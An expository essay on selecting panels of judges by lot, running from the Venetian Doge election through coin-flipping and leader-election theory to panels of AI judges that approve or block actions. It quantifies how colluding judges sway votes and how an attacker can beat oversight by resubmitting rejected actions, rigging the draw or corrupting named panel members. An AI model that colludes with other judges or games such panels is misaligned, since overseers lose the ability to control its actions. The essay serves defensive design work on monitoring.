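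The weakest point was the person who drew the lots. At first a nobleman drew them, and he might cheat. From 1328 the job went to the first boy that a certain official saw after praying at St Mark's on election day. Mowbray and Gollmann point out that a faction could have trained a boy and sent him there, since everyone knew the time and place.

They also suspect that the complexity was partly "security theatre", a public show of taking the matter seriously. Their simplified version draws nine voters by lot and has them elect 45. It does this three times, and the last 45 choose the winner. Its results differ from the original's by less than a tenth of a percentage point on their main measures.

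Mixing lots with votes does not guarantee a fair balance either. In 1528, Genoa adopted an elaborate mixture that was supposed to give 28 groups of nobles equal representation. Molinari simulated the system in *Much ado about nothing*, using data on the actual nobility, and found that it was heavily biased.

### How far a few votes go

The mathematics of small coalitions goes back to *Collective Coin Flipping, Robust Voting Schemes and Minima of Banzhaf Values* (Ben-Or and Linial, 1985), which studies how a group can produce a fair coin toss when some members cheat. Honest members send random bits, and cheaters may wait to see those bits before sending their own. This is a reasonable model of an oversight decision on which honest judges are evenly split.

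Suppose 101 voters decide by majority and ten of them collude. If the other 91 each vote by tossing a fair coin, their votes alone settle the result in the coalition's favour about 15% of the time and against it about 15% of the time. The coalition decides the remaining 70% of cases, so it wins about 85% of the time. Its influence is the chance that its votes decide the result, which is about 70% here.

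Ten colluders can usually swing a vote of 101 because ten is roughly the square root of 101. The lecture notes *Introduction to Boolean Analysis* (2025) explain that with n random votes, the number on either side typically differs from half by about √n/2, so a coalition of around √n can usually make up the difference. A smaller share of voters can therefore sway a larger electorate. With 10,001 voters, 100 colluders are only 1% of the group, but they win about 84% of the time.

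Honest judges are usually more accurate than a coin flip, which makes collusion much less likely to succeed. If each of the 91 honest judges is right 60% of the time, independently of the others, the ten colluders force the wrong result about 19% of the time. At 70% accuracy, they succeed about 0.2% of the time. The square-root coalition is therefore a threat in close cases, and an attacker who can choose what to submit will look for those.

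### Why every one-round rule has a weak spot

Some voting rules resist small coalitions better than majority voting does. Ben-Or and Linial studied one that divides the voters into blocks and returns yes if any block is unanimous for yes. With 44 voters in eleven blocks of four, random votes produce a yes about half the time. A single vote decides the outcome about 7% of the time, compared with 12% in a majority vote of similar size. But four colluders who fill one block can force a yes.

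In 1988, Kahn, Kalai and Linial, in *The Influence of Variables on Boolean Functions*, proved that some weakness of this kind is unavoidable. Take any rule that turns n yes-or-no votes into one answer and is equally likely to return either when the votes are random. At least one voter then has an influence of at least a constant times

log n / n.

An attacker can build a coalition that forces a yes by fixing the most influential voter's vote at yes, then repeating this with the most influential of the remaining voters. Each fixed vote raises the chance of a yes by half that voter's influence at that step. In a majority vote of 101, the first fixed vote raises it from 50% to 54%. With n voters, a coalition whose size grows only slightly faster than n/log n is enough to force the answer almost every time, and that is a shrinking share of the group as n grows.

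The best known one-round rule comes fairly close to this limit, tolerating coalitions of about n/(log n)² (Dodis 2006, *Fault-Tolerant Leader Election and Collective Coin-Flipping in the Full Information Model*). All these results leave out constant factors, so they describe what happens as groups grow and can't be used to calculate how many colluders would sway a panel of nine.

Letting judges send scores or whole paragraphs instead of single votes doesn't remove the weakness. Chattopadhyay and Gurumukhani (2026), in *A Resolution of Friedgut's Conjecture on Influential Coalitions*, proved that among n judges sending messages of any length, a coalition of about n/√(log n) can almost always force one of the two answers. Friedgut (2026), in *Small Influential Coalitions in $[0,1]^n$ via the Junta Theorem*, lowered the coalition size to about n/log n with a simpler proof that ChatGPT-6 Astra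 found after two short suggestions.

With longer messages, however, the coalition may be able to force one answer but not the other. Suppose each of n participants picks a number from 0 to n − 1, and the result is yes only if nobody picks 0. If everyone picks at random, the result is yes about 37% of the time. A single colluder can always force a no, but a small coalition can hardly raise the chance of a yes, because everyone outside it still has to avoid 0. A rule for approving payments could work the same way, letting a small coalition block a payment but not approve one, much like a rule that lets any monitor object.

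### Selection over several rounds

With more rounds, a group can tolerate a fixed share of colluders below one half, however large the group grows. It does this by narrowing down who will decide before voting on the answer. Dodis explains that no procedure works if colluders make up half the group or more.

Uriel Feige's lightest-bin protocol, from 1999, is the simplest example. Harvey (2015), in *CPSC 536N*, a set of lecture notes, gives these steps:

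1. Every candidate announces 0 or 1. Honest candidates choose at random.
2. The candidates who chose the less popular number stay in, and the others drop out.
3. The remaining candidates repeat the process until one is left, who becomes the leader.

Suppose there are 80 honest candidates and 20 colluders, and the honest ones split roughly 40 to 40. If all the colluders announce 0, that group grows to 60, so the other group of 40 stays in and every colluder is eliminated. If the colluders split evenly, ten of them survive alongside 40 honest candidates, and their share is still 20%. They gain only when the honest candidates split unevenly. If that split is 44 to 36, for example, 13 colluders can join the 36 and still be in the smaller group, which raises their share to 27%.

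Uneven splits are a danger mainly in small groups. With eight honest candidates and two colluders, the honest ones split 6 to 2 or more unevenly 29% of the time. Both colluders can then join the smaller side and take at least half of its places. With 800 honest candidates and 200 colluders, a split that uneven practically never happens. The danger therefore lies mostly in the last few rounds, when few candidates remain.

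Harvey estimates that if 10% of candidates are malicious, the protocol guarantees perhaps a 25% chance of an honest leader. Other procedures do better against small coalitions. *Coin-flipping games immune against linear-sized coalitions* proves that some games limit a coalition's influence to a constant times its share of the players.

A plain lottery would pick an honest leader 90% of the time, compared with 25% for the lightest-bin protocol. But someone has to run the lottery, and in a group without a trusted member that person may be a colluder. A developer who controls a reliable random number generator should use it to draw the judges. The lightest-bin protocol is for agents with different owners who trust no one to run the draw, and it assumes that every agent receives every announcement.

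Such a group can also stop before only one candidate is left. Feige showed that if fewer than half of the candidates are corrupt, the group can select two leaders, and the probability that at least one is honest doesn't shrink as the group grows. This is useful if one honest leader can stop a bad action by objecting.

Halving the group each time takes about ten rounds for 1,000 candidates. Using more than two numbers takes far fewer rounds, and their number then grows like log\* n, which is how many times you must take the logarithm of n to get down to 1. For 65,536 candidates, log\* n is 4. Chattopadhyay, Ringach and colleagues (2025) proved in *Improved Bounds for Coin Flipping, Leader Election, and Random Selection* that this is close to the best possible, because even slightly fewer rounds or shorter messages would let 1% of the participants control the result.

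### Drawing five judges from thirty

Suppose a developer has 30 judges, six of whom collude, and draws five at random for each decision. There are 142,506 possible panels, and the colluders have a majority on

20 × 276 + 15 × 24 + 6 = 5,886

of them, or 4.1%. The three terms count the panels with three, four and five colluders. If the colluders can choose their seats, they always have a majority. This could happen without any lottery fraud, for instance if the system takes the first five judges to reply and the colluders reply fastest.

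| Judges drawn | 3 of 30 collude | 6 of 30 collude | 12 of 30 collude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| 3 | 2.0% | 9.4% | 35% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 4.1% | 30% |
| 9 | 0% | 0.5% | 23% |

Each figure is the chance that colluders hold a majority of the panel. Larger panels lower that chance a lot when colluders are few, but only a little when they are many.

Asking all 30 judges would stop even twelve colluders if the honest judges never erred, but it would require six times as many judgments as asking five. It is fairer to compare a randomly drawn panel of five with a fixed panel of five. An attacker who knows the fixed panel's members can win every time by corrupting three of them. If the developer draws the five at random from 30, three corrupt judges form a majority only 0.2% of the time, and the attacker would have to corrupt 15 for an even chance of winning.

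But the 4.1% covers only panels where colluders hold a majority. If each honest judge also mistakenly approves 20% of bad actions, independently of the others, a panel drawn from the 30 judges with six colluders approves about 24% of them. Without colluders, it would approve 6%. Most of the difference comes from panels with one or two colluders, who need one or two honest mistakes to reach a majority. If honest judges err 5% of the time, the approval rate with six colluders falls from 24% to 8%.

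Irving and colleagues suggested that the judges for debate, too, be chosen at random. Wolf and colleagues drew partly on the Doge's election for their defences against deceptive drafts, but left out the lottery.

### Repeated attempts, rigged draws and shared errors

An attacker who can resubmit a rejected action gets a new panel each time. If the chance of success is 4.1% per draw, the attacker has a 34% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, and a better than even chance in 17. The developer can prevent this by keeping the same panel for every version of an action or by limiting the number of attempts.

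Whoever controls the draw can seat three colluders every time, and the votes will still look regular. Mowbray and Gollmann suggest combining random numbers from several sources, so that one honest source is enough to make the result random. But the sources must not see one another's numbers first. If each participant contributes a bit and the result depends on whether the total is odd or even, a participant who sees all the other bits before choosing can decide the outcome alone.

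Others should also be able to check the draw afterwards. *Publicly Verifiable Nomcom Random Selection* (Eastlake, 2000) describes a method of selecting a committee of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, so that anyone can verify that the selection was unbiased. The execution gate in He and Yu's system, which selects the panel again before it acts, is a similar safeguard.

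Lots also protect only against an attacker who has to choose targets before the draw. Once the five names are known, the attacker needs to corrupt only three of them, and a single elected leader is an even easier target. Venice locked up its electors to prevent this. For AI judges, the equivalent is to keep the panel secret and collect its votes quickly. A one-round majority vote is less exposed because it has no small group to target. Goldwasser, Kalai and Park note in *Adaptively Secure Coin-Flipping, Revisited* that such a vote among n voters tolerates about √n corrupt ones, even if the attacker picks them during the vote.

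Nor can a lottery correct an error that all the candidates share, because all 142,506 possible panels would make it.
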